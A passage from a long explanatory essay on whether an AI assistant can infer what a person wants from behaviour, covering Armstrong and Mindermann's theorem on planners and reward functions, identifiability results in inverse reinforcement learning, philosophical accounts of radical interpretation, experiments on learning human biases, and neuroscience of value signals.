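- f₄ puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.
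- f₅ turns a policy into the indifferent planner that always gives it out.
- f₆ turns a policy into the reward function that pays 1 for following it.

Applying f₃, then f₅, then f₁ to any compatible pair, such as the one in which sugar tempts Alice, gives the indifferent planner with zero reward. Applying f₃, then f₆, then f₂ instead gives the greedy pair, and then applying f₄ gives the anti-greedy one. Each operation takes very little code. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the available actions that keeps the best one so far.

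Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these three routes, nor f₄ on its own, ever lengthens the shortest program for a pair by more than c bits. They count two pairs as comparably complex if their shortest programs differ in length by at most c bits.

Their Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy. The proof applies the three routes to that simplest pair. Each route adds at most c bits and ends at a degenerate pair. If the simplest pair compatible with Alice's full behaviour took a million bits and c were 100, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,100 bits.

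Proposition 8 concerns the reward function people would actually regard as Alice's. If a planner p and a reward function R are together compatible with her policy, then so are −p and −R, where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Converting either pair into the other adds at most c bits to the description, because the same function, f₄, works in both directions. So for any sensible account of what Alice wants, there is an account of nearly the same length on which she wants the exact opposite.

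The extra minus signs make the sensible account more probable, but not certain. The usual way to turn program length into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every additional bit. If the minus signs add four bits, the sensible account is sixteen times as probable as its opposite, which leaves about a 6 per cent chance that Alice wants the reverse of what she seems to want. No later observation would reduce this figure, since both accounts predict the same behaviour. Which account has the advantage also depends on the programming language. In a language whose built-in search minimises instead of maximises, the anti-greedy planner would be shorter.

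### Which parts are proved

Propositions 7 and 8 prove less than the paper's title suggests. Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but it doesn't rule out that the sensible pair is too, or even that it is the simplest pair. If it were the simplest, Occam's razor would favour it by at most c bits.

To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They call this Conjecture 9 and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. A pair is sensible if it agrees with human judgments about when people act rationally. They point out that anyone who could define this exactly would probably have solved the problem already.

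They give three reasons. First, a sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human bias. For example, it must specify how much an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay, for which goods and for which people, whereas a degenerate pair contains no such information. Second, judgments about rationality differ between cultures, between people and even within one person from one occasion to the next, so a particular sensible pair reflects many choices that the policy doesn't determine. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

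These reasons make the conjecture plausible, but they don't come close to proving it. Human behaviour is enormously complicated, so the sensible pair could be long and still be the shortest way to produce it. The shortest program for Alice's behaviour might even use something like her wants. The conjecture depends on how much complexity a sensible pair adds to the policy, which nobody can measure. Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture, so the trouble with opposites would remain even if Conjecture 9 were false.

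The argument also depends heavily on the language used to measure complexity. Occam's razor would work perfectly in a language designed so that the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a billion characters. Measures of complexity in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Armstrong and Mindermann settle for a c that seems intuitively low enough. This is fair for ordinary programming languages, in which loops and minus signs take little code. A language that gave the sensible pair a short description would need a built-in theory of human wants, which would be another assumption not learned from behaviour.

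Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. The greedy pair is short but inefficient, because it has to run through the whole policy once for every possible action, so a measure that also counted running time might penalise it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair avoids this penalty, and that the other two do too if planners may read a reward function's code instead of only its values. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has at least one of these. In a note introducing Armstrong's informal version, the AI researcher Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He regards it as only suggestive for the simplicity penalties used in practical machine learning.

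### Evidence beyond the policy

A policy specifies what a person would do, but not what happens inside them when they do it. In his original post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong sets aside the brain's wiring, saying that we might learn more from it, but only with extra assumptions.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate how knowing about a person's inner workings could help identify what they want. Alice has a full house and can lose to Bob only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to enjoy a big win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will get one. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards in this hand but lead to the same action.

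If Alice were a computer program, her code could show what she wants. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. Even then, a reader has to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that. A brain has no such labels, so someone would have to work out what its parts stand for before using them to infer what the person wants.

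In the poker example, Alice's beliefs are a third unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the wider problem of how far behaviour leaves open an agent's whole model of the world, which includes its rewards.

Armstrong's own example gives less reason to hope that looking inside an agent will reveal what it wants. A simple machine presses one button repeatedly. When an outsider presses a switch, the machine moves to a second button, and pressing the switch again sends it back. After a fixed number of turns it shuts down. That is its complete program, but there are three natural accounts of what it wants. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like forced brain surgery. It may want to press the second, so that the switch releases it from an obligation. Or it may want to press whichever button it is pressing, and the switch changes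 its tastes. A machine this simple may well want nothing at all, so the example proves little about people, but it does show that a complete description of a mechanism can leave open what its goals are.

### Milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning

Long before this theorem, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they noted that many reward functions fit the behaviour of a person who chooses perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's distinction between two kinds of ambiguity.

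One kind is a matter of representation. If every reward doubles, the best policy stays the best, just as a hot day stays hot in Fahrenheit. Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change the best policy either, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes that this is safe only when the length of the activity is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, if every minute at a party earns an extra point, the best time to go home gets later.

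The other kind of ambiguity comes from seeing too little of a person's behaviour. Someone who has never come across a durian has given no sign of whether they would eat one. In principle, an observer can remove this ambiguity by watching a perfect chooser in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that the ambiguity they describe is worse. Even if Alice travels the world and faces every dessert there is, the anti-greedy planner will fit everything she does.

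Even with a known planner, though, some ambiguity remains in any single environment. The best-known form is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for arriving in a situation and takes it back on leaving. In symbols,

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the situations before and after the action a, Φ gives each situation an arbitrary number, and γ is the discount on later rewards, as in the assistance game. The bonuses cancel out over time, so they don't change which policy is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the consequence as a theorem. However much data an observer has, behaviour determines the reward function only up to such bonuses. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that rewards can also take any value in cases that never occur.

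For example, suppose Alice can have a biscuit now, worth 1 to her, or wait until tomorrow for cake. She counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value, so γ = 0.5. Two accounts of her give the same total for waiting:

| Account | Looking forward, today | Eating the cake, tomorrow | Total for waiting if γ = 0.5 | Total for waiting if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
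| She likes looking forward to cake | 5 | −6 | 2 | −0.4 |

The two accounts predict the same behaviour at her own γ, including how often she would slip up and take the biscuit. A more patient assistant that uses γ = 0.9 on her behalf will wait for the cake if it uses the first account and give her the biscuit if it uses the second.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the three planners, or models of how people choose, that researchers most often assume. The first planner always chooses the best option. The second, called Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational, chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so it takes better options more often than worse ones. Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the option, and β measures how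 reliable they are. The third planner maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

For the two noisy planners, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, someone who keeps tossing a fair coin for fun may get 3 from heads and −1 from tails, or the reverse, or 1 from every toss. The average is 1 in each case, so their behaviour doesn't show which is true. This ambiguity doesn't matter while the robot acts in the environment where it watched the person, because all the remaining reward functions rank every policy in the same order. A person who chooses perfectly reveals less than a noisy planner, because they make no mistakes that would show which mistakes are worse. An observer learns which policies are best but usually not how the others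 compare.

The guarantee no longer holds once the environment changes. If the coin now lands heads 90 per cent of the time, a toss is worth 2.6, −0.6 and 1 on the three accounts. Skalse and Abate prove that limiting the size of the change does not restore the guarantee. They use a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Reward functions that an observer can't distinguish from behaviour in one environment can be 1 apart in another that is almost the same. In the coin example, the person might get 1,000 from heads and −998 from tails, or the reverse. At 51 per cent heads, a toss is worth about 21 on one account and −19 on the other. These are worst-case results, and such extreme values are unlikely in a real person. An observer can do better by ruling out extreme rewards in advance, but that requires another assumption.

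### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers simply assume a planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that independently developed nearly the same mathematics. Both assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and both face the problem that many reward functions explain the same choices. The approach can still be very useful. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. It is safe to assume that drivers roughly get what they want from a route, since few people want to sit in traffic.

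The assumption that people are noisily rational is less safe where they have systematic weaknesses, and the data won't reveal when it fails. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring fits the noisily rational model perfectly, given a suitable reward function. If the person isn't noisily rational, the method still returns a definite reward function, which need not be theirs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which studies several interacting players, similarly assumes that they choose at least approximately well.

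How much harm a wrong planner does depends on how it is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisily rational model still identifies the best policies for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, as long as every action has some chance of occurring. Suppose Alice values three desserts at 1, 0.9 and −1, and picks them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time. The model correctly infers that the first is her favourite, but wrongly infers that she likes the other two equally. It can recover her full ranking of policies only if its sole error is about how reliable she is. Even the weaker condition fails for someone who takes cake most of the time but would be better off with fruit, and an assistant might hope to help that sort of person.

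Some small errors are far more damaging. Skalse and Abate show that if the robot is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, or about how the person's actions affect the world, the worst-case error under all three standard models is at least 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1, which they call very large. This is a problem because the models assume a constant discount rate, whereas a large body of behavioural research suggests that people discount steeply over the next few days and much less after that.

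A slight error in recording the behaviour can also do unlimited damage in principle, but the proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between their options. If Alice takes cake 50.1 per cent of the time and the robot records 49.9, it will get her preference backwards, but the mistake will matter little to her. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest excluding such near-indifferent reward functions. The results on discounting and on the effects of actions are more serious.

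One way round the problem is to learn from examples instead of assuming a planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept that behaviour alone can't determine a reward function and that favouring simple explanations doesn't fix this. They train a model on behaviours whose true reward is known, so that it learns to infer what people want directly from what they do. They prove that, given enough data, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, even if the behaviour is very inefficient or only a gesture. In experiments, it came close to the highest possible score on an existing test of learning from poor choices, and it also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks such as reaching for an object or picking one up and placing it.

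The method works only if the people it is used on behave like those in its training data, and if somebody knows the true rewards in that data. Researchers know the rewards for a robot arm because they wrote the reward function. To apply the method to Alice's desserts, somebody would first have to judge which people in a sample of cake-eaters were getting what they wanted and which were giving in to temptation.

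## Whether charity or facts about the brain settle what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves open whether something besides behaviour determines which account of what Alice wants is true. The meaning of the word "want" could rule out most of the accounts that fit her behaviour, much as the meaning of "bachelor" rules out husbands. Facts about Alice's brain could also settle what she wants, even though nobody could learn them by watching her.

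### A chess champion who wants to lose

Stuart Russell's reply to the theorem relies on what it means to want something. When the host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast asked him about Armstrong's argument in 2019, he gave the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who smiled and shook his fists when he won and was angry with himself when he lost. Logically, Kasparov could still have been an anti-greedy planner who wanted to lose every game, with a mind so backwards that he kept playing the best move he could find. His attempts to look miserable about winning would also have come out as smiles.

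Russell agrees that the story is consistent, but he thinks it empties the word "preference" of meaning. It makes no sense to say that a chess player wants to win if he resigns whenever he could checkmate in one move, or that he wants to lose if he takes every obvious win. Russell similarly thinks it would be absurd to suppose that someone who picks a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the coal but is too stupid to take it. An observer needs only to assume what he calls "minimal rationality", which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, and can then work from easy choices to hard ones. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, but only because he couldn't calculate the winning ones.

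This deals well with the opposite theories that Occam's razor couldn't rule out. If wanting something means, roughly, going for it when it is plainly within reach, then the backwards Kasparov is the usual theory of the man with the words for wanting and dreading swapped, rather than a rival to it.

Assuming minimal rationality does less to rule out the other accounts. One of them says that people want to do exactly what they do, which would mean that Lee Sedol wanted to play every one of his losing moves. This account survives because it treats people as greedy planners, and a greedy planner always makes the obvious choice. To rule it out, Russell also has to assume that Lee wanted the same thing in difficult positions as in easy ones. That is hard to doubt in a game of Go, but outside games it is a substantial assumption about how general and stable people's wants are.

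Alice's choice of dessert is an even harder case. Choosing between cake and fruit takes no calculation, so by Russell's test she prefers cake as surely as anyone prefers the money to the coal. But Russell also says that people suffer from weakness of will and do things they know they shouldn't. If so, an easy choice may not show what a person wants, and an observer has to know which easy choices involve temptation before relying on them. Russell allows that there may be cases of "genuine ambiguity" about what drives people, and thinks that he and Armstrong differ mostly in emphasis. The backwards Kasparov doesn't worry him, because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time.

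### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Russell pointed out that this is an old puzzle in philosophy, and named Donald Davidson. It goes back to Davidson's teacher W. V. Quine, who asked how a translator could learn a completely unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the speaker's answers fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part".

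Quine concluded that meaning is indeterminate, so that no fact makes one translation correct. The rabbit example alone doesn't establish this. He also held that physical facts settle every question that has an answer, and that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave. On these premises, if several translations fit those dispositions equally well, no fact makes one of them correct. Drawing the same conclusion about preferences from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires a similar premise, which the theorem doesn't supply.

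Davidson extended the problem from what someone means to what they believe and want. His interpreter has to work out all three together, because each depends on the others. For example, a woman who walks past a café may dislike coffee or may think the café is shut. To get started, the interpreter follows the principle of charity and interprets people as mostly rational and mostly right about obvious matters. The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and H. Orri Stefánsson explain in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021) that, for Davidson, such principles are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Russell's argument about Kasparov is a version of this idea.

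In *Radical interpretation* (1974), David Lewis allowed the interpreter far more evidence. He imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and what would have happened to him if things had gone differently. He then asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), stresses that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour, while Lewis's may use whatever is going on in Karl's brain. Chalmers adds that the behaviour-only approach has gradually fallen out of favour. If Lewis is right about which evidence counts, the theorem covers only part of that evidence.

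Lewis's interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational. Under Lewis's version of charity, Karl should also believe and want roughly what we would in his place. This requirement excludes the greedy account, on which Karl wants to do exactly what he does, even when he stumbles on the stairs. That account makes him perfectly rational but gives him desires that nobody else would recognise.

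The demand for rationality causes problems even by itself. Lewis and Davidson both relied on theorems from decision theory showing that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, one can calculate from them how strongly the person believes and desires various things. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that interpreters who use these theorems face a trilemma: either several interpretations remain, the method doesn't apply to ordinary people, or the interpreter needs information that the physical facts don't provide. The problem is worst for an AI assistant, because its job is to help people who aren't consistent, and because the theorems take as given the preferences it is trying to find.

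### How far charity narrows the field

Charity excludes absurd interpretations of a person. But as the philosopher Piers Rawling explains, Davidson held that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, will respect charity and fit the person's behaviour.

Suppose Alice eats cake every evening and says every morning that she wishes she had eaten fruit. One interpreter might decide that she really prefers cake and doesn't quite mean what she says, which makes her choices rational but her remark not quite honest. Another might believe the remark and attribute the cake to weakness, which makes her honest but rather irrational. Or she may want cake in the evening and fruit in the morning, which makes her honest and rational at every moment but inconsistent over time. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should find as much rationality and truth in Alice as possible, but the principle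 doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise the related difficulty that charitable people with different beliefs and desires of their own will interpret the same person differently.

Davidson considered the remaining differences between interpretations harmless, like the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The analogy doesn't hold for Alice, because the choice of temperature scale never affects which room is warmer, but her interpreters disagree about which dessert to order for her.

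Lewis, by contrast, thought that if the physical facts and the rules of interpretation still allowed conflicting answers, we had usually overlooked a rule. He was confident that the physical facts generally settle what people want, but he made an exception for people whose desires really are unsettled on the points where the answers conflict. His example was "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". Compulsion is close to Alice's trouble with cake, and it is where an answer would be most useful to an assistant.

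Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* offers a way to accept some indeterminacy without concluding that desires are unreal. Dennett thought that we credit people with beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict what they will do. A pattern in their behavior is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of their actions. By that standard, Kasparov's wish to win is real, because describing his play without it would require an enormous list of chess moves. But Dennett also held that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person, each leading to different wrong predictions, and that there might be no deeper fact about which interpreter had found the person's real beliefs.

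How much an observer can learn also depends on how rational they assume the person is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who starts out choosing badly and gradually improves, like a viewer discovering which films they enjoy. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, they can identify the favourite by guessing that it is whatever the viewer chose last. But no method can then reliably recover how much the viewer likes everything else. A viewer who ends up watching only thrillers may love comedies almost as much or may detest them.

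To recover the rest, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the viewer settles into noisily rational choice with a known level of reliability β. The gap in value between two films is then

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) × ln(pₐ / p_b)

where pₐ and p_b are how often the viewer picks each. With β = 1, someone who picks thrillers twice as often as comedies values them about 0.69 more. Minimal rationality gives an assistant the favourite, and every further number comes from a much stronger assumption about how people choose.

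### Programs that learn a person's biases

Researchers have implemented charity in software and tested how well it works. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers what someone wants, what they wrongly believe and how easily they give in to temptation, all from the same few actions. The program models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest version values a reward d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers $110 in 31 days, worth 110/32 or about $3.44 to them now, to $100 in 30 days, worth 100/31 or about $3.23. On day 30 they take the $100 instead, because $110 a day later is then worth only $55 to them.

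The program watches a person walk through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode, the walker takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to the other, nearer branch, so the walker probably wanted the café and gave in to temptation. In another episode, the walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shops.

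Evans and colleagues then showed three trips on which the walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full program put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of the fifty people who saw the same trips agreed. With a margin of error of 7 points, 54 per cent isn't clearly more than half. When the researchers gave people no background on what the walker knew or liked, temptation was a less common explanation than the walker not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop or liking the other one better. The program also rated these explanations above temptation.

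Two things limit what this experiment can settle. First, the program counts the total before discounting as what the walker prefers, so someone had already decided that the pull of nearby doughnuts is not part of the preference. Second, Evans and colleagues measured success by agreement with human judges, and they themselves want to find an alternative to that standard.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list of known biases by training a neural network to imitate the planner. Twelve kinds of simulated people moved around grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some were perfect choosers, others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of the twelve kinds also made random errors. The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible reward a machine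 earned when it acted on the wants the method inferred.

| What the method assumes | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best option | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Nothing about the planner, but the true rewards are known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| The planner is close to rational, and the network learns the rest | 86.4% |
| Nothing about the planner, and no rewards are known | 2.6% |

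The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. The network with no assumptions had learned almost nothing about what anybody wanted, yet on new grids it predicted 72 per cent of a perfect chooser's moves, against 64 per cent for the network that started from near-rationality.

The method worked when it began by assuming that people are nearly rational. Even so, an exact planning method that ignored bias beat the learned planner on all five kinds of biased simulated people who made no random errors. It scored between 96 and 99 per cent on four of them, but below 9 per cent on some who did make random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that machines will need something between a fixed list of biases and pure learning from data. Every subject was a simulation with a programmed reward function, so the experiment shows that charity helps to recover preferences that exist, but it can't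 show that real people have such preferences.

A bias can help an observer work out what someone wants, if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole. A rational person backs away whatever they want, so the observer learns nothing about their preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward that is. Most methods, however, adjust for bias one situation at a time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this discounts everyone's answers in a situation, including those of people who weren't misled.

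An assistant might also do more than watch. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who misperceive how well things turn out. Suppose a user notices only half of their good results and never mistakes a bad result for a good one. An option that works 80 per cent of the time will seem to work 40 per cent of the time, and one that works 40 per cent of the time will seem to work 20. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options work 40 and 20 per cent of the time, so an assistant cannot tell the two apart just by watching.

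Confirmation bias, the habit of explaining away evidence against what one already thinks, is easier to detect than a tendency to overlook good results. If the assistant deliberately makes the user's favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user abandons it and a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. This test can't identify a user who overlooks good results, because that user sees failures as clearly as anyone.

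Rigging the results doesn't get round the theorem, because a full policy already includes how people would react to rigged results. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that everybody otherwise learns and chooses by one particular rule, so only the bias is left to find. It is a good test for an assistant that already has most of the planner.

### Value signals in the brain

Lewis's interpreter could also look inside Karl's head. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way, because Karl isn't the only one of his kind. Facts about other people could likewise help show what Alice wants. If a certain brain state leads most people to seek something out, finding that state in Alice would be some evidence that she wants it, even on an occasion when she does something else.

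The best candidate for such a state is activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported the best-known evidence in 2006, from monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. They inferred the relative value of the juices from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, for example, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple, and every offer can be put on a single scale. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one juice on offer. Others fired according to which juice the monkey chose, and others according to the value of its choice, whichever juice it was.

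Later work linked these cells more closely to choice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) reviews findings that small fluctuations in their activity correlate with variations in what the monkey picks, and that electrical stimulation of the region can bias or disrupt its choices. In people, brain scans show that activity in the same area tracks the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes a study in which activity there tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces, though the paper questions whether the brain has a common currency.

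If cells like these held Alice's preferences, her behaviour would have one correct decomposition. Her reward function would be whatever the cells encode, and her planner would be everything that happens between those cells and the movement of her hand.

The experimenters worked out what the cells encode by inferring the monkey's values from its choices and then using those values to interpret the neurons. So an experimenter who believed that monkeys pick what they like least could read the same recordings as a record of dislike. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) cites some evidence that doesn't come from choices, such as the finding that these neurons respond less to the smell of a juice once the animal has drunk its fill. But this finding is evidence about value only if we already assume that a full animal wants less.

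Brain recordings would be more useful combined with Russell's minimal rationality. Researchers could learn to recognise the signal in easy choices, where nobody doubts what the person wants, and then look for it in difficult ones. If Alice's signal for fruit were stronger than her signal for cake while she reached for the cake, that would be evidence of temptation that her behaviour can't provide. This method would require a single signal that means the same thing in easy and difficult choices, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

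*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) explains that these cells respond less steeply to value when the range of values on offer is wider. If a cell's firing goes from 0 to 20 spikes a second over that range, two drops of juice produce 10 spikes a second when the largest offer is four drops, but only 4 when it is ten. The monkeys' preferences didn't change with the range, so something later in the process must correct for it. Anyone reading Alice's preferences from such cells would have to know how the rest of her brain uses their signals, which is part of the planner.

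It is also unclear which part of the brain to read. Value signals appear in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus too, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that experiments that damaged or switched off the orbitofrontal cortex have had conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the middle part of the region left choices unchanged. But Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, conclude that the region helps compare the values of options.

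Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021, arguing that the brain may not, by default, use a common scale of value. Animals could learn directly what to do in each situation, and people could use rules of thumb instead of adding up an option's merits. Neural activity could still rise and fall with value in the laboratory, because it may track something else that does, such as how much attention an option attracts. The idea that there must be a common scale came from economics. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that perfectly consistent choices mathematically require one, so neuroscientists expected to find it. There is less reason to expect one in people whose choices aren't perfectly consistent.

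There is good evidence that some neurons track value in simple, repeated choices, and Hayden and Niv's case doesn't refute the juice experiments. Inferring everything a person wants from such signals is harder. Even if the signal were clean, researchers would have to decide when to measure it. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023) separates the value signals that accompany choosing a reward, learning from it and consuming it. If Alice's value signal is stronger for cake while she is choosing and stronger for fruit while she is eating, a brain scan can establish both facts without settling which dessert she wants.

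### Values as a summary of reward signals

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), look for values in the brain but don't expect to find them in particular cells. They begin with a television showing a computer-generated object that they call a squirgle. The squirgle exists only on the screen, yet a viewer can learn about it, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and be wrong. It counts as a thing because describing the pictures as one object seen many times is far shorter than listing them. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense. Wentworth and Lorell compare the reward signals in a person's brain to the pictures on the screen. On their account, the person's values are the consistent valuation that best compresses those signals, and the person's opinions about their own values are estimates of that valuation.

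This is close to Dennett's idea, applied to signals in the brain instead of behaviour. It gives an assistant something to be right or wrong about, and it distinguishes a change in values from a discovery about them. A man who thinks he values power, and then feels squeamish about trampling on people to get it, has made a discovery if he would have felt squeamish all along. If a woman's reward signals shift lastingly when she has a child, her values have changed. Readers commenting on the post raise the case of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it and then find it rewarding. A single value, keeping the body in balance, may describe both reactions more briefly than two opposite values would, in which case the rats' values haven't changed.

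Wentworth and Lorell concede that if no consistent valuation compresses a person's reward signals well, a sceptic who says that there is nothing for the person's opinions to be about would be entirely correct. They offer no measurements, and the brain has separate signals for choosing and consuming, which is some reason to doubt that one valuation would compress them well.

Even successful compression might not produce an exact answer. A defender of the account compares values to the temperature of a gas. In the standard statistical model, slightly different temperatures could have produced the same particle speeds, so knowing every particle's speed would still leave a little uncertainty about the temperature. That uncertainty is about 8 per cent for 100 particles and negligible for the number in a room. If values are like this, a complete record of Alice's brain could precisely identify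 the wants that show up every day but leave a wide range of possible preferences about a choice she faces once, such as a career.

Drugs are the hardest case for the account. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television whose screen turns half blue. The viewer concludes that the set is faulty, not that the squirgle it was showing has become a blue square. They say people likewise recognise the rush as interference with their reward signals and don't treat it as evidence about their values.

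A commenter objects that many people don't disown their craving for a drug. Some say that the drug is awesome and that they want more. The commenter thinks the difference depends on how people feel about the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. Those who find the thought unpleasant, perhaps because of what others would say, describe the craving as an intruder, while those who find it pleasant call the craving something they want. Disowning a craving would then be part of a person's self-image, not a discovery about faulty signals. The commenter's milder example is an allergy pill that makes someone drowsy. At first they blame the pill for getting in the way of their work, but at some point they decide that they simply want to sleep, even though the pill's effect hasn't changed.

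One reply is that the thought of oneself taking the drug also produces reward signals, so the self-image is already in the data. That seems fair, but it makes both the craving and the disgust part of what the person values and gives no reason to discard either. Compression doesn't obviously give one, since a daily user's rush and craving are among the most regular features of the record, and a short description would probably include them. Wentworth and Lorell leave them out because drugs are a well-known way of hacking reward signals, but calling this hacking requires already having an idea of what the signals should have been.

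### Whether people have true values at all

Some alignment researchers conclude that people have no true values independent of how they are modelled. On this view, a person is a collection of atoms, with no list of values written in the brain. To infer values, somebody has to decide which atoms count as the person, which circumstances to consider the person in, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the result to new situations. Different decisions produce very different values, and none of the decisions is privileged.

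Critics have replied that this shows only that the inference is hard, and that one model of the person, with particular values in it, could still predict them far better than its rivals. They are right that difficulty alone doesn't prove there is nothing to find. But predictive success is a poor test of whether a model has the values right. Shah and colleagues' network was least accurate about what people wanted when it was best at predicting what they did. Some decisions on the list also involve more than missing evidence. Researchers could check a guess about how Alice will react to something new by waiting to see, but it is much harder to say what evidence would show whether her evening choice or her morning regret should count when the two conflict.

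Another reply is that if there were no fact about what a person wants, there would be no fact about whether an AI was serving them, and so no alignment problem to solve. That would follow if wants were completely indeterminate, but nothing here suggests that they are. An AI that brings Alice cake for dessert fails her on some charitable interpretations of what she wants, but one that brings her a lump of coal fails her on all of them.

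## Experiments in which the question shapes the preference

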